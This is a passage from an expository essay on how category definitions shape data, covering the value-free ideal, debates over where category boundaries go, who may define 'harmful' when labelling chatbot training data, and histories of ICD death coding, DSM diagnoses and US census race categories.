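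### Whether facts stated in categories can be value-free

Scientists let moral and social values influence what they study, but many have held that such values should play no part in deciding whether a claim is true. Philosophers call this the value-free ideal. Ludwig (2015), in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, argues against it as follows:

1. Whether many scientific statements are true depends on which kinds of thing scientists choose to recognize.
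2. Those choices often depend partly on moral and social values.
3. The truth of many scientific statements therefore depends partly on moral and social values, so the ideal fails.

Suppose a zoo keeps Bengal and Sumatran tigers. It has one species of tiger if a species is a population whose members can produce fertile young together, but two if a species is the smallest group with a distinguishable line of descent. A biologist can't settle the number by studying the tigers more closely, because it depends on which definition is used.

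Biologists usually choose between these definitions according to what they want to explain. The interbreeding definition separates mosquitoes that look alike, which helped explain the distribution of malaria in Europe, but it is useless for organisms that reproduce without sex. Ludwig replies that social concerns influence what people want explained, and that the mosquito case seems important because malaria kills people. Social concerns sometimes influence classification more directly. Recognizing the Alabama sturgeon as a distinct species would place it on the endangered list, so an industrial group on the Alabama River fought the classification until a lawsuit in 2000 secured the fish's protection.

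One could reject the argument by claiming that nature has exactly one correct set of kinds, which leaves no choice to make. Ludwig admits that the argument fails if this is true, but observes that even philosophers who believe it about physics rarely extend it to biology or psychology. It would be even harder to believe about labels such as "unhelpful" or "harassing".

A more promising reply is that researchers can state the definition along with the result. The biologist can report one species under the interbreeding definition and two under the other, and both statements are true regardless of anyone's values. Ludwig answers that researchers must pick a definition before they know what data to collect. Early researchers on domestic violence based their definition largely on the experience of white middle-class women, so they never collected the data that would have shown what other women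 experienced, and stating the definition with their results could not have supplied it.

This answer shows that values affect which facts researchers end up with. It doesn't show that values affect whether a result is true once the definition is fixed, so a modest version of the ideal is still defensible. That version is harder to defend for labeled data than for a scientific report. A dataset can include its definitions, but the chatbot is trained on the reward model's score without the condition "under this guideline's definition of harmful".

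### Alexander and Davis on where boundaries go

If people choose categories partly for their own purposes, it may seem that no choice can be mistaken. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) comes close to saying so in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories*. He imagines telling King Solomon that a whale is not a fish. Solomon doesn't care about genes or tiny hairs. He needs to know which of his two ministries should handle whale oil, and for that purpose whales belong with fish, because the ministry on the coast has ships and the one inland has hunters on horseback.

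Alexander separates questions of fact, such as whether whales have hair, from questions about category boundaries, such as whether whales are fish. He compares setting a category boundary to drawing a national border, which he says can be stupid, in that it serves nobody's goals, but can't be factually incorrect. He makes this argument to defend classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with, partly because doing so can relieve severe distress.

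Davis (2019) replied in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* that a boundary can be wrong if it fails to capture any statistical structure in the world. The post uses dolphins and numbers as its examples, but in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, Davis later called it a "stealth reply" to Alexander and explained that claims about transgender people need empirical support and can't be made true by definition.

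Davis asks what a category allows people to predict. Someone who hears that dolphins are water-dwellers can correctly guess that they have fins and a streamlined shape. But if that person classifies dolphins as fish and recalls that 97% of known fish species lay eggs, they will wrongly guess that dolphins do too. In a numerical example, one group of objects clusters around (1, 2, 3), another clusters around (2, 4, 6), and someone calls both groups "Foo". If people know only that an object is a Foo, their best guess for its last two values is 3 and 4.5, which fits neither group. A person who sees a first value of 2 and still predicts 4 and 6 is relying on the old distinction while refusing to name it.

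Another of Davis's examples shows how much information can be lost. Suppose a third of jobs have high pay, real authority and an impressive title, and the rest have none of these. A job's title then carries 0.918 bits of information about its pay, enough to tell whether the pay is high. If employers, out of kindness, give impressive titles to half of the other jobs, this falls to 0.252 bits, and job-seekers can no longer learn much about pay from a title.

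Each writer concedes a good deal. Davis accepts that the sailors' grouping of dolphins with fish was legitimate, because the world contains more than one real structure, and that people's values can determine which properties they attend to. In a discussion of the follow-up post, *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (Davis, 2021), he goes further. The number 2 is closer to 3 than to 12,342 in size, but closer to 12,342 if what matters is whether a number is even, so which numbers belong together depends entirely on the feature chosen. He still claims that once people have decided what they want to predict, the data determine the boundary. Alexander added a note in December 2019 saying that the world usually suggests only a few plausible definitions, with worsening penalties for departing from them.

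Alexander and Davis still disagree about what counts as a good reason to move a boundary. Alexander would accept an odd boundary to spare people suffering. Davis thinks this confuses changing a description with changing the world. He contrasts two people who decline to call a pill poison, one because it won't hurt humans and the other because the manufacturer might sue.

The ibuprofen reply raises the same issue. A developer who worries that follow-up questions annoy customers could define "harmful" so that the brisk answer counts as safe. On Davis's view, it is better to keep the label as it is and give it a smaller weight in the chatbot's score. The developer gets much the same behavior, and anyone who later reads the labels can still find the replies that endanger a few people.

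Davis also argues that adopting a category that misclassifies some share of cases is equivalent to lying about that share. One commenter objected that nobody is deceived if the speaker announces the new boundary, since listeners can adjust. That seems right about deception, and NVIDIA did announce that it counted "Needs Caution" as safe. But an announcement doesn't restore the lost information, and a model trained on the merged labels isn't given the announcement.

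Davis's argument is about categories people use to make predictions. Developers also use training labels to specify what a system should reward, and no data can determine what it ought to reward. But a developer who has settled on an aim can still choose categories that defeat it. For example, if a developer wants to prevent injuries but merges blunt replies with dangerous ones, that is a mistake by the developer's own standard.

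### Construct validity

Social scientists have long measured disputed concepts, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) recommends their methods to computer scientists. The paper distinguishes a construct, such as socioeconomic status, from its operationalization, the procedure that produces a number or label for it. Construct validity is the degree to which the procedure measures what it is supposed to measure.

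People often confuse disputes about measurement with disputes about values. Britain's welfare benefit system, Universal Credit, could count two monthly wages of £1,000 as £2,000 of income for one month if both arrived within the same assessment period. Everybody involved agreed on what monthly income was, but the procedure measured it incorrectly. The American risk tool COMPAS estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. A critic might say that arrests are a poor record of crimes, which is a dispute about measurement. Another might say that courts should consider danger to the public and ignore minor offenses, which is a dispute about values and would remain even if the arrest records were perfect.

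Researchers usually test validity in several ways, and most of the tests suit a label such as "harmful":

- Coverage: does the scheme have a place for every kind of harm that its definition includes?
- Agreement with other measures: do pharmacists reviewing the same replies flag the same ones?
- Independence from other qualities: does the label respond to rudeness when its definition mentions only injury?
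- Prediction: do people who follow replies labeled "harmful" come to harm more often?

Whether a scheme passes these tests doesn't depend on whether people agree with its definition. This position lies between Alexander's view of categories as borders and the hope for one correct taxonomy. Two developers who define harm differently may both have defensible schemes, but a third whose harm label mostly tracks tone has a bad scheme under either definition.

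Developers can't use the tests to choose a definition. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people hold several conflicting understandings of it, and the same is plausibly true of harm. They want developers to debate such values openly, because the people a system affects are least able to join the debate once it is expressed in mathematics. They don't claim that later stages are free of values, since each measurement involves further assumptions. Thick concepts make it even harder to separate choosing a definition from measuring, because a developer may discover what "harassing" was supposed to mean only when annotators bring back difficult cases.

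### Who may define "harmful"

If evidence can rule out bad schemes but can't select a single good one, someone needs the right to choose among the rest. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators might play, and who has that right differs for each role.

Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to label. The designers define "harmful" and can overrule any annotator who disagrees. OpenAI's InstructGPT team worked largely this way. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. This makes responsibility clear, because the company can't blame the annotators for the result. It also gives a few employees control over a definition that affects everyone who uses the product.

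Under the evidence model, annotators supply information that the designers lack. If the label concerns a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, the category should follow the best available knowledge, and a pharmacist's objection to the definition should count for more than the designer's convenience. If it concerns what a community finds offensive, the community's usage sets the standard, and the designers need a representative sample of it. The designers write the definition in both cases, but they can get it wrong, because no one is entitled to set it at will.

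Under the authority model, annotators have the authority to decide what counts as harmful because of whom they represent. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. No single annotator has this authority, and a group has it only if it is random or representative, the designers agree to be bound by its decisions, and those decisions express some reasonable view of harm.

One objection is that the designers still select the values and the method of combining votes. Coyne answers that governments also create independent agencies and then leave them alone. But an agency usually can't rewrite its own mandate. If the form offers only "safe", "harmful" and "other", even a perfectly representative panel can't decide that chatbots should ask about other drugs first. Authority over the answers is therefore worth little without some authority over the categories. Collective Constitutional AI gives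 an outside body more of that authority, since a representative group chooses the principles and a language model then applies them. However, how the model interprets words such as "harmful" still depends on its pretraining text, so the group has less control over what the principles mean than over how they are worded.

Coyne warns against carelessly mixing the roles. A developer who tells annotators to use their own judgment and then removes those who disagree with the company gets neither independent evidence nor a public mandate. If the developer also advertises the result as the public's choice, people who never had control over it appear responsible for it.

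For Coyne, the appropriate model depends on the kind of standard behind the question. He recommends the evidence model for medication doses and offensiveness, the authority model for political controversies, and mainly the extension model for matters of style. The ibuprofen reply doesn't fit neatly into any one of these. Experts can determine how often the drug is dangerous for people on blood pressure tablets, but the number of people a chatbot should trouble with an extra question to protect one of them is not a factual matter. Coyne advises developers to split such judgments into separate dimensions and collect each in its own way, which a single "harmful" label makes impossible.

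The three models also imply different responses to the third annotator of the ibuprofen reply, who found no fitting category. On the extension model, the annotator should ask the designers and accept their answer. On the evidence model, the annotator's hesitation is a finding about the scheme, which a majority vote for "safe" discards. On the authority model, the annotator is asking for a category that the scheme doesn't offer, and a developer who takes the panel's authority seriously needs a procedure for adding one.

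## The record of medical coding

Governments sorted deaths by cause long before anyone trained a model on labels. Most now use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a list of codes that the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. A doctor writes down what a patient died of, and a coder or a computer program turns the words into a code, so together they do the job of an annotator. Officials then count the codes.

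### Who wanted which categories

When William Farr began compiling England's death statistics in 1839, he found an alphabetical list that ran from "abortives" to "worms". According to *History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death* (Moriyama, Loy and Robb-Smith, 2011), Farr hoped to draw conclusions about public health from the numbers, so he needed categories with enough deaths in them. He rejected physicians' detailed schemes and gave no separate category to diseases that were rare in England. He grouped epidemic diseases into one class because their toll showed how healthy a place was. He divided most other diseases by organ and ended each organ's list with a residual category for uncommon or ill-defined conditions.

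Marc d'Espine, a Geneva physician, objected that sorting by organ would scatter tuberculosis and syphilis across the list, so that nobody could see the total for either. In 1853 an international congress asked the two men to write a common list. They couldn't agree, and in 1855 each presented his own. D'Espine grouped diseases by their nature, with headings such as "gouty" and "herpetic". The congress adopted a compromise of 139 items, which few countries used unchanged.

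In 1893 Jacques Bertillon, chief of statistics for Paris, produced the list that did spread. He thought that headings based on the nature of diseases lost their meaning over time, while the individual diseases stayed recognizable. He therefore sorted mainly by organ, as Farr had, but kept tuberculosis together and subdivided it by site, so d'Espine's total was still available. He also added residual categories for "other diseases of" a given organ where he thought they were needed.

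Farr and Bertillon mainly wanted to count deaths. The sixth revision, in 1948, added illnesses that people survive and a section on mental disorders, and hospitals began using the ICD to index their records. *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data* (Naghavi, Makela and colleagues, 2010) states that these wider uses brought in many codes that make sense as a reason to see a doctor but not as a cause of death. ICD-11 took effect in 2022, and in February 2025 WHO added a module for conditions recognized in Ayurveda, Siddha and Unani medicine, so that health systems offering such treatment can count it.

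### One cause per death

The standard death certificate has two parts. In the first, the doctor writes the immediate cause of death on the top line and works down to the disease or injury that started the chain. The second lists other conditions that contributed. Official statistics count only the starting disease or injury, called the underlying cause. Farr had already justified this choice on the grounds that preventing the first event prevents the rest. The rule also keeps the number of causes counted equal to the number of deaths.

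Moriyama and his coauthors quote an example from the biostatistician Raymond Pearl, in which a woman with breast cancer has an operation, catches pneumonia afterwards and dies. She wouldn't have needed the operation if she hadn't had cancer, she would have lived at least a while longer without the operation, and she might have been cured if she hadn't caught pneumonia. Pearl concluded that the cause of death depends on the definitions one adopts. The underlying-cause rule selects the cancer, so the main statistics leave out the operation and the pneumonia.

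Early rules for choosing among causes of death openly served the people who used the figures. When one of two causes was an infectious disease, Bertillon told coders to prefer it because statistics on these diseases were "particularly interesting to the sanitarian".

The coding of COVID-19 deaths showed how much a selection rule can matter. In April 2020 WHO told coders to choose COVID-19 as the cause of death whenever it appeared in the first part of the certificate, unless the death had a clear alternative cause such as an injury. *COVID-19 as cause of death* (Harteloh, 2025) used the ordinary rules to recode the 51,288 Dutch certificates from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned the disease, leaving out accidents, suicides and violence.

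| Rule for choosing the underlying cause | Share of certificates assigned to COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| WHO's special instruction | 94% |
| COVID-19 must start the chain in the first part | 76% |
| As above, but certain contributing diseases take precedence | 49% |

The last rule treats COVID-19 the way coders already treated pneumonia. If a certificate mentions a condition such as dementia, diabetes or cancer, coders regard the pneumonia as a consequence of that condition. The number of COVID-19 deaths counted from the same certificates was therefore almost twice as high under one rule as under another.

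Harteloh prefers the ordinary rules and argues that WHO's instruction mixed people who died from COVID-19 with people who merely died with it. But the 49% figure also has a problem. If a woman with dementia catches the virus and dies, the rule attributes her death to dementia, even though Harteloh accepts that such patients would have lived longer without the infection. WHO wanted to track the spread of an epidemic, and for that purpose her death should be counted under COVID-19.

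A death certificate now lists an average of three causes, so counting only one per death leaves out two on average. Harteloh could recount the deaths because the certificates still exist and the doctors had written down the other conditions, which therefore never became hidden context.

### Garbage codes

Farr complained in 1840 about death certificates that gave the cause as "old age", "sudden death" or "visitation of God". Since 1996 epidemiologists have used the term "garbage codes" for causes that are useless for public health. The garbage codes in *Public health utility of cause of death data* (Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) include impossible causes such as senility, symptoms such as back pain, vague entries such as cancer of an ill-defined site, and intermediate causes such as heart failure.

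A garbage code can be accurate. A doctor who writes "sepsis" may be right that an infection overwhelmed the patient's body, and the entry might help a hospital plan its intensive care. But malaria, diabetes and a road crash can all lead to sepsis, and a health ministry would respond differently to each. Some garbage codes are residual categories, such as "unspecified stroke", while others, such as sepsis, name a definite condition at the wrong point in the chain of causes leading to death.

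The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) estimates deaths by cause around the world. It sorts causes into three broad groups: infectious, maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions; noncommunicable diseases; and injuries. Johnson and colleagues, who work on the study, divide garbage codes into four classes according to how much each code narrows down the true cause.

| Class | What the code establishes | Example |
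|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cause could be in any of the three broad groups | Sepsis |
| 2 | The broad group | Unspecified unintentional injury |
| 3 | A family of causes within the group | Cancer of an ill-defined site |
| 4 | The disease, but not its type | Unspecified stroke |

In 2015, or the nearest year with data, classes 1 and 2 together accounted for between 3.7% and 67.3% of registered deaths, depending on the country. Countries with lower incomes and less schooling tended to have higher shares. The ICD was the same everywhere, so a good scheme doesn't guarantee good labels. The shares also varied within countries. In Brazil, they ranged from 8.5% in the state of Espírito Santo to 29.5% in Bahia.

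Training doctors to fill in death certificates has reduced the use of codes in the first three classes in places such as Peru and the Philippines. Class 4 codes are harder to reduce because a doctor without a CT scanner often can't tell whether a stroke came from a clot or a bleed. The doctor should then record "unspecified stroke", and pressure to be more specific would only lead to guesses.

### Moving deaths out of garbage codes

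GBD researchers use four methods to reassign garbage-coded deaths to plausible underlying causes, a process they call redistribution. The percentages are shares of all garbage-coded deaths from 1980 to 2019.

- Multiple-cause analysis (32.2%) uses certificates that list, say, sepsis together with a usable underlying cause. Researchers estimate how often each disease leads to sepsis and extend the result to countries without such records, in most cases with the help of an index of health care quality.
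- Negative correlation (27.8%) relies on the fact that when coding improves, "unspecified stroke" shrinks and the specific types grow. A statistical model estimates what the shares would be if almost no strokes were unspecified.
- The impairment method (0.4%) covers conditions such as anemia. It divides the deaths according to which diseases cause the impairment among the living.
- Proportional redistribution (39.6%) divides the deaths among plausible causes in the same shares as the well-coded deaths of people of the same age group and sex in the same place and year.

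This example uses invented numbers to show how the proportional method works. Suppose 1,000 women in one age group die in a year, and doctors record 400 deaths from heart disease, 320 from cancer, 80 from diabetes and 200 as "ill-defined". Of the 800 usable certificates, 50% list heart disease, 40% cancer and 10% diabetes, so the method assigns 100 of the ill-defined deaths to heart disease, 80 to cancer and 20 to diabetes. The last column shows what all the women really died of, supposing an investigator could find out.

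| Cause | Recorded | Added | After redistribution | True total (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 400 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Cancer | 320 | 80 | 400 | 340 |
| Diabetes | 80 | 20 | 100 | 160 |
| Ill-defined | 200 | – | 0 | 0 |

In this example, doctors almost always recognized cancer but often missed diabetes, so they gave the vague code to 6% of the women who died of cancer and half of those who died of diabetes. Redistribution still produced a complete table with the right total, but the table had 60 too few diabetes deaths and 60 too many cancer deaths.

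Bayes' rule shows where the error comes from:

P(cause k | garbage code) ∝ P(garbage code | cause k) × P(cause k)

Proportional redistribution is correct only if deaths from every cause are equally likely to get the garbage code. Johnson and colleagues call this a strong assumption. There is good reason to doubt it, because the diseases that doctors find hard to recognize are the most likely to end up under a vague code.

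Ignoring the garbage codes relies on the same assumption as redistributing them proportionally. An analyst who drops the 200 ill-defined deaths and reports percentages of the other 800 gets 50%, 40% and 10%, as the proportional method does. A developer who deletes every example labeled "other" and treats the rest as typical also makes this assumption.

The more elaborate methods depend on other assumptions. Researchers must decide which causes are eligible to receive the deaths. Multiple-cause analysis also assumes that patterns in countries with detailed records hold elsewhere once the model adjusts for differences such as the quality of health care. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the method is partly circular, because it uses the study's own earlier estimates of how many people die of each disease. If those estimates attribute too many deaths to one disease, the method will also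 assign it too many garbage-coded deaths, and the error will carry over into the next round of estimates.

The results of redistribution are hard to check. The ideal test would use deaths with both a garbage code on the certificate and a reliable autopsy, but Naghavi and colleagues point out that deaths investigated that thoroughly rarely get garbage codes. Their redistribution raised recorded maternal deaths by 40% on average. This is at least compatible with separate audits of maternal deaths, which had found that the true number was between 0.9 and 2 times the recorded one, but that range is wide. The smoother time trends after redistribution are weaker evidence, because when Naghavi and colleagues wrote some of the rules, they favored ones that avoided sudden jumps between ICD revisions.

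These choices can change the estimated trend for a whole country. The 2010 round of the GBD study found that China's age-adjusted death rate from ischemic heart disease had risen from 55.7 per 100,000 in 1990 to 70.1 in 2010. The 2013 round used the same data sources and found almost no change, with 115.4 in 1990 and 115.9 in 2013. *Mortality trends for ischemic heart disease in China* (Wan, Ren and colleagues, 2017) traces the difference to a single garbage code, chronic pulmonary heart disease, in which damaged lungs strain the heart. The 2010 round assigned all of these deaths to chronic lung disease. The 2013 round assigned some of them to ischemic heart disease, which flattened the trend because it added more deaths in the early 1990s than in later years.

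Wan and colleagues analyzed 102 areas of China and found that the death rate rose by about 5% a year. But they too classified chronic pulmonary heart disease as lung disease, so their result doesn't show which classification was right. A Beijing investigation they cite provides better support for theirs. It traced 96.6% of cases to chronic lung disease, which is strong evidence, but only for one city in the 1980s. The 2015 round went back to the earlier method, and the rise reappeared.

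### Counting the same deaths twice

Bertillon remarked that countries wanted to be comparable with each other "but above all comparable with themselves". After a revision of the ICD, they can use double coding to keep their own figures comparable. For each cause, statisticians divide one count by the other:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new version / deaths assigned to it under the old version

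The experts preparing the 1929 revision already recommended this kind of comparison. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001), from the statistics center of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, made one using 1,852,671 American death certificates from 1996.

| Cause | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Coders now treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions |
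| Septicemia | 1.1949 | Takes precedence over pneumonia, and now includes septic shock |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | Any mention of Alzheimer's now counts |
| All cancers | 1.0068 | Gains and losses nearly cancel out |

ICD-10 assigned 30% fewer deaths to influenza and pneumonia than ICD-9 did for the same death certificates. CDC's *Comparability Ratio* puts the ratio at 0.6974, the lowest in its table of causes. The drop came mainly from a change in the rule for choosing between pneumonia and another condition on the same certificate, not from a change in the definition of pneumonia. The new rule moved the deaths to heart disease, stroke, cancer and other causes. A labeling scheme's rules for choosing between categories can therefore matter more than its list of category names.

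The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Massachusetts Deaths 1999* shows how officials use the ratio. The state recorded 2,897 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 under ICD-9. Multiplying that count by the ratio, 0.6982, gives 2,023, the number to compare with the 1999 count under ICD-10. Without the adjustment, the state could have attributed a drop of almost 900 deaths to medical care or a mild winter when it came only from the change in categories.

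A category can have a ratio near 1 even when the deaths counted in it have changed. Cancer gained deaths that coders had previously assigned to pneumonia and lost others to HIV and to growths of uncertain behavior. Its total hardly changed, but a researcher following individual patients would find many of them under a different heading.

Ratios also may not hold for other years, demographic groups or countries. Under ICD-9, coders put "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia, and doctors were using such wording more often each year. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio for Alzheimer's disease might have reached 1.8 or 1.9 if they had used deaths from 1999 instead of 1996. CDC warns that a national ratio may not apply to a single age group, race or sex. According to *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis*, ratios differ so much between countries that one country's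 results are unlikely to hold for another, and most European countries have never done the double coding.

Leaving some deaths out of these studies creates a further problem. In the American study, the software rejected about a fifth of the year's certificates, and clerks had coded only 13,703 of those by hand when the results were published. Anderson and colleagues thought serious bias was unlikely for the causes they reported, but *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* notes that the records left out of similar studies in Italy and Canada were probably the most difficult to code. A change in the rules is likely to matter most for such records.

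These ratios are a weaker guide to trained models than to statistics. Suppose a developer trains one model on the ICD-9 codes for these deaths and another on the ICD-10 codes. If both fit their labels well, the second will give "influenza and pneumonia" an average probability about 30% lower. But the developer can't use the ratio to work out which patients' predictions will change most, whether the first model still separates the reassigned deaths from the others internally, or how a chatbot would behave if such a model scored its answers. Health algorithms that learn from spending records raise a different problem, since their labels were never meant to measure illness.

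### Deciding what counts as a disorder

Counting the same cases under two schemes shows how many change category, but not which scheme is right. Psychiatrists have argued about that question more publicly than most. In December 1973, the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove homosexuality from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which American psychiatrists use to make diagnoses.

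Gay activists had been disrupting the association's meetings since 1970, and they had evidence for their position. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had reported that experts reading personality test results couldn't tell gay men from straight men and didn't rate the gay men as less well adjusted. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the change, argued that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair social functioning. Many gay people had neither problem, so homosexuality in itself didn't qualify.

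Opponents replied that a departure from normal sexual development was a disorder whether or not anyone suffered from it. They forced a referendum in 1974, in which 58% of those voting upheld the trustees' decision. Hooker's results bore on a factual question and would have counted against removal if they had come out the other way, so critics go too far when they still cite the vote as proof that psychiatric categories are mere politics. But the results mattered only to people who accepted distress and impairment as the test, and no study of gay men could show that this was the correct definition of "disorder".

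The category also persisted in other forms after the association removed it. The association replaced it with a diagnosis for people distressed by their orientation, renamed that diagnosis in 1980 and deleted it in 1987. Distress about sexual orientation then remained as an example under "sexual disorder not otherwise specified" until 2013, so anyone who checked only the named diagnoses would have dated the category's end 26 years too early.

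ICD-10 classed "transsexualism" as a mental disorder. ICD-11 replaced it with gender incongruence, a lasting mismatch between a person's experienced gender and assigned sex, and put the new category in a chapter on sexual health. Campaigners wanted to end the stigma of a psychiatric label, but many health systems pay only for treatment that has a code, so removing the category altogether could have left patients without care. Moving a code to another chapter need not change how many people receive it, so the comparability ratio could be 1 even if the move reduced stigma.

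Farr's old complaint came up again at about the same time. WHO had planned to include "old age" in ICD-11 in place of ICD-10's "senility". Some researchers who study aging welcomed this, hoping regulators would then consider treatments for aging itself. Organizations for older people and many doctors objected that the term would encourage discrimination and give doctors an excuse to stop looking for a treatable disease. WHO withdrew the term before ICD-11 took effect and substituted "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity".

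A health ministry learns no more about why somebody died from the new wording than from the old, though the new wording may be less insulting. Doctors can also still write what they like. Queen Elizabeth II's death certificate, from September 2022, lists "old age" as the only cause.

### When the leftovers outnumber the rest

The fourth edition of the DSM (1994) named two main eating disorders. Anorexia required, among other things, that a woman had missed three menstrual periods in a row. Bulimia required binges and attempts to make up for them, such as vomiting, at least twice a week for three months. Patients received the diagnosis "eating disorder not otherwise specified" if they starved themselves but still had periods, binged and vomited once a week, or binged without purging.

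This leftover diagnosis became the most common one in the group, and in many clinics half or more of the patients had it. They could be as ill as patients with the named disorders, but clinicians could learn little from the label about what was wrong, and researchers had mostly tested treatments on those other patients.

DSM-5, published in 2013, stopped requiring missed periods for a diagnosis of anorexia and lowered the frequency threshold for bulimia to once a week. It also made binge-eating disorder a separate diagnosis and added one for people who severely restrict their food without worrying about their weight or shape. Ornstein and colleagues (2013) double-coded just over 200 young patients, using the old criteria and the proposed new ones. The share with a leftover diagnosis fell from about 62% to 33%. Anorexia rose from 30% to 40% and bulimia from 7% to 12%, while the new food restriction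 diagnosis accounted for 14%.

The recount left these patients no better or worse understood. Part of the fall came from splitting new diagnoses out of "other", which preserves information. The rest came from widening the definitions of anorexia and bulimia, so that "bulimia" now covers people who binge once a week as well as people who binge every day. The share of "other" can therefore fall because a scheme has become more precise or because its named categories have become coarser, and the percentage alone doesn't distinguish the two.

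DSM-5 also replaced "not otherwise specified", the label for cases that didn't fit the criteria, with two options throughout the manual. Under "other specified", the clinician records why the patient doesn't meet the criteria, for example that someone has every feature of anorexia except a low weight. "Unspecified" is for clinicians who choose not to give a reason or don't yet know enough. The reasons recorded under "other specified" can inform a later revision, provided that busy clinicians take the time to write them down.

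Removing a residual category can also cause problems. DSM-5 put depressive and bipolar disorders in separate chapters, each with its own residual categories, and dropped the general "mood disorder not otherwise specified". Clinicians in emergency rooms had to pick a chapter even when they couldn't yet tell which kind of disorder a patient had. The 2022 revision, DSM-5-TR, brought back "unspecified mood disorder" so that clinicians could leave the question open.

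## The record of census and crime categories

Americans now fill in their own census forms, so they annotate their own race and that of their households, whereas a patient has no say in the code on a death certificate. Officials still choose the census categories and decide what to do with answers that don't fit them.

### Race categories since 1790

The first American census, in 1790, sorted people into free white people, slaves and "all other free persons", so it had a residual category from the start. Jensen and Jones trace later changes to the list in *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity*. Officials added "mulatto" in 1850 and "Chinese" in 1870. In 1890 they added "quadroon" and "octoroon", for people with a quarter or an eighth Black ancestry, but dropped both after one census because the data were inaccurate. The census listed "Mexican" as a race only in 1930.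 "Korean" appeared in 1920, disappeared in 1950 and came back in 1970.

For most of the U.S. census's history, census takers decided each person's racial category, usually by looking. The 1930 instructions included the "one-drop" rule, which classified anyone with any Black ancestry as Black. The Census Bureau began mailing forms to households in 1960, and self-description gradually replaced the census taker's judgment.

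The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets standards for federal statistics, issued a list of races for the whole government in 1977. OMB (2023) later explained that agencies needed consistent figures largely to enforce new civil rights laws. The list had four races: white, Black, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Asian or Pacific Islander. A separate question asked whether a person was Hispanic. Ventura and Flores (2025), in *The “Rise” of Multiracials?*, describe this arrangement as a compromise. Activists wanted the census to identify Hispanic people as a minority, while some officials insisted that Mexicans and Puerto Ricans were white. The Census Bureau also feared that many people wouldn't answer a question that treated "Hispanic" as a race.

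By the 1990s a small movement, led mostly by white women married to Black men, was asking for a multiracial category for their children. Civil rights groups objected that it would shrink the counts that civil rights enforcement depended on. In 1997 the Office of Management and Budget decided to let people mark more than one race. To satisfy the civil rights groups, agencies would count anyone who marked white and one minority race as a member of that minority for legal purposes. Only 2.4% of people were listed under more than one race in the 2000 census, and 2.9% in 2010.

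### How the multiracial count more than tripled

The 2020 US census counted 33.8 million multiracial people, or 10.2% of the population, up from 9 million in 2010. Newspapers reported a "multiracial boom". The Office of Management and Budget's standard for racial categories was the same in both years, but the Census Bureau had changed the form and the way it coded the answers.

The 2020 census form added a line under "White" and another under "Black" where people could print their origins. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an outside review of the count, write-in answers to the race question rose from almost 38 million to almost 336 million.

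The Census Bureau's *Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs* (2021) explains that in 2010 the Bureau kept only the first 30 characters of each write-in answer and gave it at most two codes. In 2020 it kept 200 characters and gave up to six codes. In one example, a person answers the race question with "Cuban", "Thai" and "Filipino". In 2010 coders gave priority to races over Hispanic origins, so they ignored "Cuban" and recorded the person as Asian. In 2020 they coded all three. Since OMB didn't recognize "Hispanic" as a race, they put "Cuban" in the residual category, "Some Other Race", and counted the person as multiracial.

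The new codes could also add a race to the one a person had marked.

| Box marked | Origin written in | Race recorded in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| White | Mexican | White and Some Other Race |
| White | An American Indian tribe | White and American Indian |
| White | South African | White and Black |
| Black | Dominican | Black and Some Other Race |
| White | Lebanese | White |

The 2010 census form had no write-in line under the "White" or "Black" box, so a person who marked only "White" or only "Black" would normally have been counted as having one race.

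The Census Bureau defends the change as giving a fuller record of what people wrote, since coders no longer had to rank some answers above others. Its *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (2021) attributes the differences from the 2010 totals largely to design, processing and coding, along with some demographic change, and advises caution in comparing the two years.

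Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, argue that the Bureau confused where people's families came from with how they see themselves. In 1994 the Bureau had defined a person's race as the one with which they "most closely identify". A woman who marks only "White" and mentions Argentina has said how she identifies, but the algorithm counts her as multiracial. Country of origin is also a poor guide to race. Starr and Pao quote a former Bureau employee who pointed out that most South Africans in the United States are white. But they go too far in writing that white people with any origins outside Europe became multiracial, because the OMB standard treated Middle Eastern and North African origins as white.

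The dispute is about construct validity. The new procedure may be a reasonable measure of mixed ancestry, but the Bureau presented the results as a more accurate picture of how people identify. A model trained to predict the "multiracial" label from the 2020 records would largely learn to detect Latin American origins, because 60% of the people with that label were Hispanic.

### How much of the increase was real

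The Bureau could have measured how much each cause contributed by double coding, the method statisticians used when the disease classification changed. But it has never published a count of the same people under both the 2010 and 2020 procedures. The National Academies therefore concluded that nobody can know each cause's contribution, although they thought the new procedures played a major role.

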